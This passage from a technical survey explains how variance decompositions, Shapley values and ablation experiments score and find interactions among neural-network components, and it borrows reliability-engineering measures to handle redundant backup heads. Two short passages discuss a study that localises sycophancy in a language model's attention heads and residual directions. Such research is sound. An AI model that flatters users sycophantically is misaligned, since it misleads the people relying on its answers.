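| 2 | 70.0% (78.5%) | 57.4% (26.4%) | 59.5% (26.7%) |
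| 4 | 75.4% (50.2%) | 78.0% (44.9%) | 63.1% (35.6%) |
| 8 | 81.6% (76.4%) | 81.4% (63.6%) | 67.7% (40.0%) |

With two blocks, the swap ranking beats the zeroing ranking by 12.6 percentage points (interval 6.6 to 18.6), but the zeroing ranking does no better than a random pair at that size. With four blocks, the zeroing ranking has the higher accuracy. With eight, the accuracies are nearly equal, although the swap ranking preserves more of the logit difference. The swap ranking therefore seems to find a good pair of blocks, but the test doesn't show a general advantage for pruning.

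They also calculate that keeping eight blocks would remove 54.3 million parameters, 43.6% of the model, reasoning that zeroing a block's output is equivalent to deleting the block. That equivalence requires zeroing the output at every token, but they zeroed it only at the last one. The "deleted" blocks still processed the subject's tokens, and the remaining attention blocks could use the results. Deleting the parameters would remove that processing too, so the accuracies in the table don't show how a pruned model would perform.

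### Decomposing an activation by factors in the prompt

Much of the trouble with the swap score comes from treating blocks as independent inputs. A researcher can avoid this by using features of the prompt as the inputs and an activation as the output. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) do so in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, using prompts about meetings. A typical prompt says that a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and that this is the same length of time as from May 13 to a date the network has to complete. The network must add the gap between the first two months to the third, which gives July.

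They use every combination of three months, which makes 1,728 prompts, and repeat the experiment with ten variations of the names, nouns and dates. Because the months vary independently and no combination is missing, the classical decomposition holds exactly. If $\phi$ is the residual stream at the last token after a given layer, then

$$\phi = \mu + h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_{12} + h_{23} + h_{13} + h_{123},$$

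where $h_{12}$, for example, is the interaction between the first and second months. Each term is a vector. Its average squared length, divided by that of $\phi - \mu$, is a Sobol index for an output with many coordinates. (The shares they report leave out the 408 prompts in which a month repeats, so they aren't exactly Sobol indices.)

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the share of $h_{12}$ peaks at layer 15, counting from zero. At that layer, $h_{12}$ depends mostly on the gap between the two months. Its share starts to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the share of the three-way interaction $h_{123}$ rises sharply and $h_{123}$ becomes organised by the answer. The network thus seems to compute the gap first and the answer a few layers later. Arora and colleagues found the same order in seven models, and with weekdays, hours and musical notes as well as months.

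To test whether the network uses this information, they subtracted one term at a time and ran the remaining layers. The intact model had the correct month among its top three guesses on 85.4% of prompts. This accuracy fell sharply when they removed $h_{12}$ around layers 15 to 17 or $h_{123}$ after layer 17. Removing $h_{23}$ or $h_{13}$ made almost no difference, although both terms depend just as clearly on the gaps between their months. Control experiments suggest that such patterns can arise merely because the two words occur together in the prompt, but the pattern in $h_{123}$ disappeared when the prompt no longer included the task.

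Two further tests strengthen the causal interpretation. Shifting $h_{12}$ by the difference between two gaps moved the predicted month accordingly, and replacing $h_{12}$ with the corresponding term from prompts about hours restored most of the accuracy lost when it was removed. Keeping only the mean and $h_{123}$ in the later layers gave better accuracy than the intact model. Some of the variance in the other terms must therefore reduce accuracy, so a term can account for a large share of an activation's variance without being useful.

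The experiment shows when and where information about the months appears, but it doesn't rank heads or MLP blocks as component attribution does. It also needs a prompt for every combination of months, so adding a fourth month would raise the number of prompts from 1,728 to 20,736.

### Decomposing activations by changes to an image

In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) studied three older image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. The inputs to their sensitivity analysis were random alterations of the image (such as blurring, rotating or erasing a rectangle), the order of those alterations, the class of the object, and whether the image came from the training data. The outputs were the activations of individual units throughout the network.

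In deeper layers, the first-order index of the class was higher and the alterations had less influence, as one would expect of a network that learns to recognise objects under varying conditions. Some units deep in the network were still sensitive to simple changes such as removing the colour. The order of the alterations had low first-order indices but high total indices, so it mattered mainly in combination with other inputs.

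Kharyuk and colleagues used two sampling designs. In the first, they applied every alteration in a set to every image and computed Sobol indices. In the second, each alteration had a random switch that determined whether it was applied. They used Shapley values there because an alteration's settings depend on its switch. But they scored each switch and its settings together, and these groups are independent, so Sobol indices for the groups would also have been valid. Any difference between their Sobol and Shapley results may come as much from the images, which were more heavily distorted in the first design, as from the scores.

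To test whether the scores reflected real sensitivity, they used the scores as masks that damped or amplified activations. A mask made from the scores for blurring, for example, should have a distinctive effect on performance on blurred images. Masks made from first-order indices and Shapley values had the expected effect for blurring, erasing, hue and the removal of colour, though not in every network. Total indices mostly failed this test, perhaps because a total index includes interactions with so many other inputs that it no longer singles out one alteration.

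They also looked for object classes whose output units were especially sensitive to a particular alteration. In AlexNet, the three classes most sensitive to erasing a rectangle were "screen", "television" and "monitor", which makes sense because an erased rectangle looks like a blank screen. Amplifying the activations most sensitive to erasing made the network predict these classes more often.

Other cases are less convincing. In VGG11, "cliff dwelling" is the most sensitive class for five different alterations, including a horizontal flip, with first-order indices between 0.12 and 0.21. The five indices sum to 0.89, which would leave little variance for the object's class or anything else. The paper suggests explanations from the photographs, such as strong sunlight on the cliffs. The result could also come from sampling error that affects all five estimates, especially since VGG11 had only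 a quarter as many samples as the other two networks.

### Hoeffding concept bottleneck models

The decomposition can also be part of the model itself. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "beak" or "markings and lanes for traffic", and then computes the class from those scores alone. The second step is usually linear. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear step with a sum of curves, one for each concept, obtained from the Hoeffding decomposition of a more flexible model.

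The concept scores come from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. For each class, the method fits an ensemble of decision trees to the scores and decomposes the ensemble's output with the Hoeffding decomposition for dependent inputs, which uses hierarchical orthogonality. It drops concepts whose terms account for too little of the output variance, then refits the model with the rest. The experiments keep only single-concept terms, so the final model contains no interactions.

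They aim to avoid what they call interconcept leakage, in which a model includes an irrelevant concept because the concept's score carries information about relevant ones. For example, a linear model of photographs of lakes gave "streetlights and road signs" a positive effect. They prove that the Hoeffding decomposition assigns nothing to a concept that adds no information about the class once the relevant concepts are known. This guarantee resembles the one that proportional marginal effects provide for ignored inputs, and it has a similar weakness.

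The proof assumes that the concept scores have a joint density and that this density stays above some positive minimum for every combination of possible scores. Bénard and colleagues call these assumptions mild, but they can fail because all the scores come from the same image embedding, which typically has a few hundred dimensions. If there are at least as many concepts as dimensions, the scores determine one another too closely to have a joint density, and the theorem does not apply. Even with fewer concepts, the second assumption seems doubtful, since it is hard to imagine an image that scores high on "on-ramps and off-ramps" and as low as possible on every other concept related to roads.

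The method still works well in practice. One test on six datasets added irrelevant concepts, made from the scores of real ones plus noise. These made up 42% to 78% of the concepts in linear models that used an average of five concepts per class. In Hoeffding models of the same size, they made up less than 4% on five datasets and 24% on the sixth, a collection of 200 bird species with about 30 images each. With five concepts, the Hoeffding models were more accurate than the linear ones on ImageNet (61% versus 41%) but less accurate on the birds (40% versus 44%), where the simpler linear model is easier to fit because there are so few images per species.

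Concept scores suit Sobol-style analysis better than network components do, because no concept score feeds into another. The final model also uses the terms of the decomposition directly, so it certainly depends on them. That dependence is no longer certain when the method is used to explain an existing network. Bénard and colleagues tried this with a detector of vehicles, aircraft and boats in overhead images. With five concepts per class, their model explained 65% to 76% of the variance in the detector's logits, compared with 40% to 52% for a linear model. These figures measure how well the concepts predict the detector's output, but a concept can predict it well without corresponding to anything the detector computes.

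## What have random ablations shown about neurons, heads and their interactions?

When a researcher switches components on and off at random, the switches cause every change in the output. The switches are also independent of each other, so the Hoeffding decomposition applies exactly. These experiments have been good at finding the few components that a network cannot work without. They have revealed less about interactions, because how two components interact can depend on how much of the rest of the network is switched off.

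### Components as players

In an ablation game, the players are the components, and the value $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the components in $S$ are active. For the toy network at $x = z = 1$, the output is $m_A + m_A m_B + m_C$. B adds 1 if it joins after A and 0 if it joins before, so its Shapley value is 0.5. A adds 1 if it joins before B and 2 if it joins after, so its value is 1.5. C always adds 1, so its value is 1. The values sum to 3, the output of the intact network.

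These scores divide up the output, whereas a Shapley effect divides up the variance that the masks produce. With fair masks, the Shapley effect of A or B is its first-order index plus half of the interaction between them, which is 1/15 of the variance.

| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the output | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, as a share of the output | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |
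| Shapley effect on the variance, fair masks | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1 |

If C lowered the output by 1 instead of raising it, its Shapley value would be $-1$ but its Shapley effect would stay at 0.27. Unlike the Shapley value, the Shapley effect also changes with the masking rate.

### Fourier coefficients are Sobol indices in disguise

Interpretability papers usually analyse ablation games with a Fourier transform. With the masks recoded as $s_k = \pm 1$, as before, any function of $n$ switches can be written as

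$$v = \sum_T c_T \prod_{k \in T} s_k ,$$

where the Fourier coefficient $c_T$ is the average of $v \prod_{k \in T} s_k$ over all $2^n$ masks. Suppose we know the masks in a set $A$ and average over the rest. Every product that includes a mask outside $A$ averages to zero, so $E[v \mid s_A]$ is the sum of the terms for subsets of $A$. The Hoeffding decomposition subtracts the terms for the smaller subsets, which leaves $G_A = c_A \prod_{k \in A} s_k$. Its variance is $c_A^2$, and therefore

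$$S_A = \frac{c_A^2}{\sum_{T \neq \emptyset} c_T^2} .$$

When masks keep each component independently with probability 1/2, a squared Fourier coefficient divided by the total variance is a Sobol index. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists formulas that convert the coefficients into other scores. For example, a component's "influence" is the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets that contain it, which equals its total Sobol index times the total variance. The paper measures how well a simplified model reproduces the network by its $R^2$, the share of variance it explains over random masks. The best additive model, which has one score per component and no interactions, therefore has an $R^2$ equal to the sum of the first-order indices.

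In this notation, the Shapley value of the output is

$$\phi_i = 2 \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{c_T}{|T|} ,$$

so the coefficients of pairs, and of all other sets of even size, drop out. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, motivate Shapley values with two neurons that help when both are present or both absent, and do harm when only one is present. But if no other neuron is involved, each neuron's loss when it joins first exactly cancels its gain when it joins second, and both get a Shapley value of zero. Their Shapley effects on the variance are one half each.

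### Filters and experts

Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by Shapley value. A filter is a unit of a convolutional network that responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image. The value of a set of filters was the network's accuracy when every other filter's output was fixed at its average, without retraining. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference.

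A filter's Shapley value is defined as its average contribution over sets of every size. Removing about 10% of the filters at random already breaks the network, so a filter added in random order joins a broken network about nine times out of ten. Ghorbani and Zou skip those runs and count the contribution as zero. The score is therefore roughly a tenth of the average damage from removing the filter while fewer than a tenth of the others are missing, which makes it more relevant to the intact network than the definition suggests.

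To repair a face classifier, they scored its filters by their contribution to accuracy on a dataset balanced by sex and skin colour, then removed the filters with the most negative scores. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. The sign of the score mattered here, because a variance share is never negative and so could not have separated the harmful filters from helpful ones.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the same idea, under the name Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, to a wider range of networks. Their version also allows outputs with many coordinates, so in a network that generates faces, each filter gets a separate Shapley value for every pixel. Removing a cluster of filters that contributed to teeth produced faces smiling with closed lips.

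The largest test by Dixit and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight MLP blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. Each layer routes a token to two of its eight experts. They scored how important each of the 256 experts was for arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in the second layer scored far higher than the rest on every task, and the model performed almost as well without the other seven in that layer.

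Dixit and colleagues then removed experts in order of their arithmetic scores and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy started at about 65% and fell by only 14% after they removed the 70 lowest-scoring experts, but it dropped to zero after they removed the top 40. The 70 experts might do nothing useful for arithmetic, or some might do the same work as others. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions are not enough to distinguish these cases, and they leave pairwise interactions for later work.

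### A game that leaves out the output

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) also reports Shapley values for the heads of TinyLlama, a language model with 22 layers of 32 heads, but calculates them without ablating any heads. For each of 500 GSM8K problems, the method records the tokens that each head attends to most. The value of a set of heads is the joint entropy of these records, which measures how much they vary between problems. The calculation does not use the model's output, so a head can score highly even if no later part of the model uses what it computes.

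Computing the exact Shapley value would require every subset of heads, so the paper uses an approximation with only single heads and pairs:

$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \neq i} I(i;j) ,$$

where $H_i$ is the head's own entropy and $I(i;j)$ is the information that two heads share. The plus sign is wrong. If the value is entropy, the pair term is $H_{ij} - H_i - H_j = -I(i;j)$, because shared information makes a pair worth less than its two members separately. The paper's general formula gives this sign too. Its appendix derives a value of minus the entropy plus a constant, then drops the minus sign for single heads while keeping its effect on pairs. The resulting score rewards redundancy that a Shapley value would penalise.

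Leaving out sets larger than pairs causes another large error. The paper reports that almost every pair of heads in BERT's first layer shares 6.215 nats of information. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 examples allow, so each head's record identifies which example produced it. In this limiting case, every head should get an equal share. With 32 such heads and entropy $H$, the exact Shapley value is $H/32$, but the paper's formula gives $16.5H$. Correcting the sign gives $-14.5H$, and the omitted triples alone would add $155H$. The paper defends the approximation for systems in which higher-order interactions are weak or mostly redundant. But the one triple term it quotes for GPT-2, $-5.4$, is about as large in magnitude as the pair terms, which range from 5.4 to 6.2.

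If the other heads in a layer identify the problem, then $I(i;j) = H_i$, and the score is just $16.5H_i$. The high scores in TinyLlama's middle layers may therefore only reflect attention patterns that vary more there. The ranking is still somewhat informative about usefulness in GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. When fewer than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less.

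### How much of the effect is additive?

COAR's linear model of ablations can be used to test additivity directly. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* reports the correlation between the linear model's predictions and the network's outputs for new random sets of ablated components. The square of this correlation is approximately the share of the variance in the outputs that the linear model explains.

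| Network | Components | Share ablated | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 | 55% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 42% |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 5% | 0.83 | 69% |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 1% | 0.89 | 79% |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 | 5% | 0.58 | 34% |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 | 1% | 0.66 | 44% |

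These percentages are approximate lower bounds on the sum of the first-order indices, because errors in estimating so many scores also reduce the correlation. Interactions could still be substantial in Phi-2 and ResNet-50. An additive model can be useful even when it explains less than half of the variance. For example, ablating eight ResNet-50 filters selected with COAR cut accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% without affecting overall accuracy.

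The additive share depends on how much of the network is masked. In the toy network, if each component stays on with probability $p$, the interaction's share of the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1+p)(2+p)} ,$$

which is 6.7% for fair masks but only 0.8% when 5% of components are off. The COAR experiments deliberately use light masks because a heavily ablated model may no longer represent the original. Removing 15% of the filters already made the ResNets much less accurate, although it did little harm to a vision transformer. Halving the activations in ResNet-18 instead of zeroing them kept the correlation above 0.75 at most ablation rates up to 40%. The additive model therefore seems to work best as a description of small disturbances.

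Ablating one component at a time disturbs the network least, but it poorly predicts the effect of ablating several together. In ResNet-50, the sum of single-ablation effects correlated at only 0.34 with the actual effect of ablating 5% of the filters, compared with 0.65 for COAR.

Ablating more heads at once can make the important ones easier to find. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that ablating heads individually barely changed the output for most samples. It also ranked heads by ablating many at once. Rankings from ablation rates above 50% needed fewer heads than rankings from lower rates to reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. If many heads share a task, a low ablation rate may leave enough of them active to hide each one's contribution.

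### Measuring interactions

Interaction indices start from the difference between a pair's joint contribution and the sum of its separate contributions, with a set $S$ of other components active:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S) .$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all sets $S$ that exclude the pair, giving every size of set equal total weight:

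$$I_{ij} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{S} \binom{n-2}{|S|}^{-1} \Delta_{ij}(S) .$$

In the toy network, it is 1 for the pair A and B and 0 for the other two pairs. It is $+1$ for an AND circuit and $-1$ for an OR circuit, so it keeps the sign that a squared Sobol index loses. The Banzhaf interaction index instead gives every set equal weight and equals $4c_{ij}$. Similar indices exist for larger groups.

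The choice of sets matters because $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ can change sign. Suppose three heads each add 1 to a logit difference, and the network answers correctly if the total is at least 2. The heads don't interact if we measure the logit difference. If we measure accuracy instead, any two heads interact by $+1$ when the third is off, because both are needed, and by $-1$ when it is on, because either is enough. Both indices average these values to zero. If the third head stays on with probability $p$, the average interaction is $1 - 2p$, which is 0 when each head is off half the time and $-0.9$ when each is off 5% of the time.

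### ProxySPEX

With 96 heads there are 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples, and a direct search over larger groups quickly becomes impossible. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) made the search feasible by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. They use the mathematics of error-correcting codes to choose masks from which they can recover those coefficients. They prefer Fourier coefficients to interactions measured from an empty network, which amplify noise because an interaction among ten components, for example, adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs.

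ProxySPEX needs far fewer runs because it makes another assumption, that large interactions usually come with large effects from their subsets. Butler and colleagues checked this on the words of film reviews and on images with captions. For the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets with one feature fewer were also among the largest. The method has four steps:

1. Draw random masks that keep each component with probability one half, and run the network with each mask.
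2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask. Each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the trees before it.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. In the tests on text and images, about 200 were enough.
4. Re-estimate the retained coefficients by regression if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The conversion in the third step is exact. Consider the part of the toy network's output that comes from A and B, $m_A + m_A m_B$. A tree can split on A first and predict 0 if it is off. If A is on, the tree splits on B and predicts 1 or 2. The second split is equivalent to $\tfrac32 + \tfrac12 s_B$, half the sum of its two branches plus half their difference times $s_B$. Doing the same at the first split, with 0 as the other branch, gives

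$$\tfrac34 + \tfrac34 s_A + \tfrac14 s_B + \tfrac14 s_A s_B .$$

The coefficients of separate trees add together. The weakness is that training chooses one split at a time. If two components matter only in combination, splitting on either one alone does not reduce the error, so the trees can miss the pair. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with five-way interactions and no smaller effects.

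### Interactions between heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, using 5,000 random masks for each group of 96 heads. The value of a set of heads was the model's accuracy on 120 American history questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark. They set the outputs of ablated heads to zero and scaled up the remaining outputs in each layer to compensate.

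They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. On the 111 remaining questions, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with an additive model, at all three pruning levels and in all three groups of layers. The ProxySPEX choices also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. With so few questions, each accuracy has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing than any single one.

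Interactions accounted for more of the variance in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer cannot feed one another the way A feeds B in the toy network, so their interactions must arise later in the computation or from the way the experiment measures the output.

The rescaling is one source of interactions, because it makes a head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer are active. But I estimate from the formula that if a layer had 32 heads whose unequal contributions simply added up, rescaling would turn only about 3% of the variance into interactions.

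 The same rescaling applies at every depth, so it does not readily explain the trend.

The interactions more plausibly come from using accuracy as the value. As in the example with three heads, contributions that simply add up in the logits can interact when the experimenter counts only right and wrong answers. This explanation seems especially likely in layers 30–32, where little computation follows the heads. Repeating the experiment with a logit difference as the value would test it.

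Estimating interactions may not be worth the effort if the goal is only to locate important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used an additive method to find five heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics. Ablating them did about as much damage as ablating five heads chosen by ProxySPEX, although the additive method searched all 1,024 heads with fewer runs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original number of runs and searched only three layers. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that complex interactions remain difficult to interpret even when SPEX or ProxySPEX finds them.

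### From masked networks to the intact one

Masks drawn by fair coin flips switch off about 48 of the 96 heads in a group. Of 5,000 such masks, only about two would leave more than two thirds of the heads on. The masks therefore give ProxySPEX almost no direct evidence about what happens when only one or two heads are missing, and an interaction measured with half the heads off could have the opposite sign when nearly all of them are on. The pruning test leaves this question open because it also evaluates networks with many heads missing. It supports using the interactions to decide what to prune, but not to explain how the full model answers a question.

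Heavy masking is less artificial for a network trained with it. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier while randomly dropping half of its filters, and it then tolerated the removal of almost half of them, starting with the lowest-scoring. There is no reason to expect a language model trained without such dropping to handle masked states sensibly.

A researcher can check a particular pair in the intact network by ablating each component separately and then both together. If the separate ablations lower the output by $d_i$ and $d_j$, and the joint ablation lowers it by $d_{ij}$, the interaction with everything else active is

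$$\Delta_{ij} = d_i + d_j - d_{ij} .$$

The interaction between components is positive if ablating them together does less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, as in an AND circuit, and negative if it does more, as in an OR circuit.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in a language model, compared the effect of ablating six influential heads together with the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was only 0.17 to 0.24 times that sum. The paper concludes that the heads compensate for one another, but backup heads should have small separate effects and a large joint one. The ratio would be about one sixth if removing any one of the six did as much damage as removing them all. The heads may each be necessary for the same computation, or the measure of damage may stop rising once that computation has failed.

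## How should redundant components be scored?

Reliability engineers deliberately build backups into systems, so they have had to decide how to score a part that another part can replace. A part with a backup can look unimportant by one of their measures and indispensable by another. Each measure roughly corresponds to a kind of ablation experiment, which helps explain why experiments on redundant components seem to disagree.

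### Two parts in parallel

Suppose a system has two pumps and works as long as at least one of them does. Each pump works 90% of the time, independently of the other. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the reliabilities of the pumps, the reliability of the system is

$$h = p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2 = 0.99 ,$$

so it fails 1% of the time. Four measures of importance give very different numbers.

- Birnbaum importance, which Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the system's reliability when the part certainly works minus its reliability when the part has certainly failed. For either pump it is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.
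- Risk achievement worth is the system's failure probability when the part has failed, divided by its normal failure probability. For either pump it is $0.1/0.01 = 10$.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of system failures to which the part contributes. To calculate it, engineers list the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of parts whose joint failure stops the system. A part's score is the probability, given a system failure, that every part in at least one of its cut sets has failed. Here the only cut set is the pair of pumps, so each pump scores 1.
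- Joint reliability importance is the change in one part's Birnbaum importance when the other part goes from failed to working. Pump 1 is worth 1 if pump 2 has failed and 0 if it works, so the score is $-1$. This is the same difference of differences as the interaction between two ablated components.

When two pumps are redundant, each has low Birnbaum importance because the system usually keeps working if one fails. Each also has the highest possible Fussell-Vesely importance, because the system fails only when both pumps fail.

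Rausand points out in *Component Importance* that a part's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on its own reliability, only on the reliability of the other parts and how the parts are connected. If pump 2's reliability drops to 60%, pump 1's Birnbaum importance rises to 0.4 and pump 2's stays at 0.1. A part's score therefore depends a good deal on how reliable its backup is.

Engineers choose between measures based on the decision they face. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Davis and colleagues recommended risk achievement worth for finding the features that most need to stay reliable. To decide which features to improve, they recommended risk reduction worth, which compares the present risk with the risk if the feature were perfect.

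### When parts fail together

The 1% failure rate holds only if the pumps fail independently. A common-cause failure is an event, such as a power cut or a design fault, that disables several parts at once. Suppose a power cut stops both pumps 1% of the time and each pump still fails 10% of the time overall. The system then fails 1.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate for independent failures. If power cuts stop both pumps 5% of the time, the system fails 5.3% of the time.

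Dependence also makes the importance measures ambiguous. In the first case, an operator who learns that pump 1 has failed should estimate an 18% chance that pump 2 has also failed, because a power cut may have stopped both. If the operator switches pump 1 off for maintenance, the chance that pump 2 fails is still 10%. The risk achievement worth is therefore 10 for an observed failure but 5.5 for a deliberate removal. This is again the difference between conditioning and intervening. Rausand considers Birnbaum's definition unusable for dependent parts because it treats the system's reliability as a function of the individual reliabilities alone.

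Even when parts are independent, a group of them may be significant for risk when none of its members is. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned of this in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee quoted one set of thresholds in use, by which a part is highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2, or if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 100.

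Suppose a plant has four parallel pumps, each 90% reliable, and also fails 1% of the time for other reasons. Each pump has a Fussell-Vesely importance of about 0.01 and a risk achievement worth of 1.09, so none counts as highly significant. Removing all four would make failure certain and raise the risk about 99-fold. The committee advised the experts who classify parts to also consult sensitivity analyses and alternative methods, because any threshold is partly arbitrary.

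### From pumps to components

For the two pumps, the Birnbaum importance of pump 1 is $1 - p_2$. Setting $p_2 = 1$ gives 0, the effect of ablating one component in an otherwise intact network. Setting $p_2 = 0$ gives 1, the effect of ablating it after its backup is gone. At $p_2 = 0.9$, the importance is 0.1, which is the average of these two effects weighted by how often the backup works. Random masks that keep each component with probability 0.9 would give the same average.

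Risk achievement worth also corresponds to ablating one component in a working network, but it divides by the normal failure rate. An intact network has no failure rate on a single prompt, so a researcher would need its error rate over many prompts. Risk reduction worth resembles restoring a component in a damaged network. Fussell-Vesely importance has no common counterpart. The closest would be a count of the failed masked runs that had lost a minimal cut set containing the component, which requires knowing the cut sets.

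Restoring one of two failed pumps compares the same two states as removing the last working pump, but in the opposite direction. In a network, the two experiments usually differ. Ablating a component after ablating its backup leaves everything else intact, whereas restoration normally starts from a run on a corrupted prompt, in which most other activations are wrong too. Restoring one component may then not be enough, as in an AND circuit.

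*Gotta Catch them all* compares adding directions to the residual stream with removing them. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for one type of sycophancy, 86% for another and 40% for a third. Removing such directions from sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the entire layer. The paper attributes the contrast to redundancy, which is plausible, but the removal percentage is relative to the disruption from zeroing the layer, not to the sycophantic shift. The removal also applied only to the last token, so earlier tokens could still have carried the information.

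Components of a neural network can also fail from a common cause. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the late heads that write the recipient's name all rely on earlier heads to find it. Independent masks rarely switch off all the late heads at once, but a confusing prompt or damage to the earlier heads can disable them all.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers who mapped the IOI circuit found three "name-mover" heads that copy the recipient's name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they named backup name-movers, took over much of the copying. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported similar compensation between whole layers of a larger language model. This effect, in which later components make up for an ablated one, is called self-repair.

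*The Hydra Effect* also gives two equations that show why compensation is hard to interpret. Let the prompt supply a number $u$, let an early component output $x = u$, and let the final output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ comes from a later component. Two choices of $f$ make ablating $x$ harmless:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

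With erasure, the output is zero whether or not the early component $x$ works. With self-repair, the output is always $u$, because the later component supplies whatever is missing. Ablating $x$ doesn't change the output in either case, even though only the self-repairing network has a backup.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., July 2026) measured how redundant the IOI heads are, using the logit difference between the two names. This difference, which the paper calls the margin, averages 2.57 in the intact network. Ablating the three name-movers lowers it by 0.28, and ablating the eight documented backups lowers it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven lowers it by 1.30, although their separate effects sum to 0.67. For random sets of eleven heads, the effects are approximately additive.

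These figures give the value of each group with and without the other.

| Group removed | Loss of margin, other group present | Loss of margin, other group already removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Eight backups | 0.30 | 1.02 |

The groups behave much like the two pumps, with a joint importance of about $-0.7$. They also have a common cause of failure. Ablating the earlier heads that steer attention away from the repeated name lowers the margin by 1.31, about as much as ablating all eleven late heads.

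To find backups, Gong and colleagues ask which components matter more once a known set $S$ has gone. Write $z_M$ for the logits after ablating the set $M$, and $z_\emptyset$ for those of the intact network. For each candidate $u$ they measure two changes,

$$\delta_u = z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u \mid S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$

and the score is the growth in size, $\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$. Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit change over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network, averaged over prompts. A component that is equally important before and after the removal scores zero. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 ablated runs per prompt.

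No score computed for one component at a time in the intact network can always replace this comparison. Gong and colleagues prove this with a backup component that has no effect until $S$ is removed. In the intact network, the backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that never has any effect.

The growth also has an exact link to interactions. Let $\delta_M = z_\emptyset - z_M$ be the effect of ablating a whole set. It can be written as a sum of terms $I_T$, one for each non-empty subset $T$ of $M$. For a single component, $I_{\{u\}}$ is its separate effect. For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two separate ones, and larger sets follow the same pattern. Since $\delta_{u \mid S} = \delta_{S \cup \{u\}} - \delta_S$, every term without $u$ cancels, leaving

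$$\delta_{u \mid S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}} .$$

One comparison therefore captures only the sum of the interactions of every order between $u$ and the removed set. Including the higher orders would matter for a backup that acts only when two name-movers are both missing, because tests on pairs would never detect it. In the IOI circuit, higher orders add little. Pairwise interactions alone ranked a documented backup above another candidate 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the full method.

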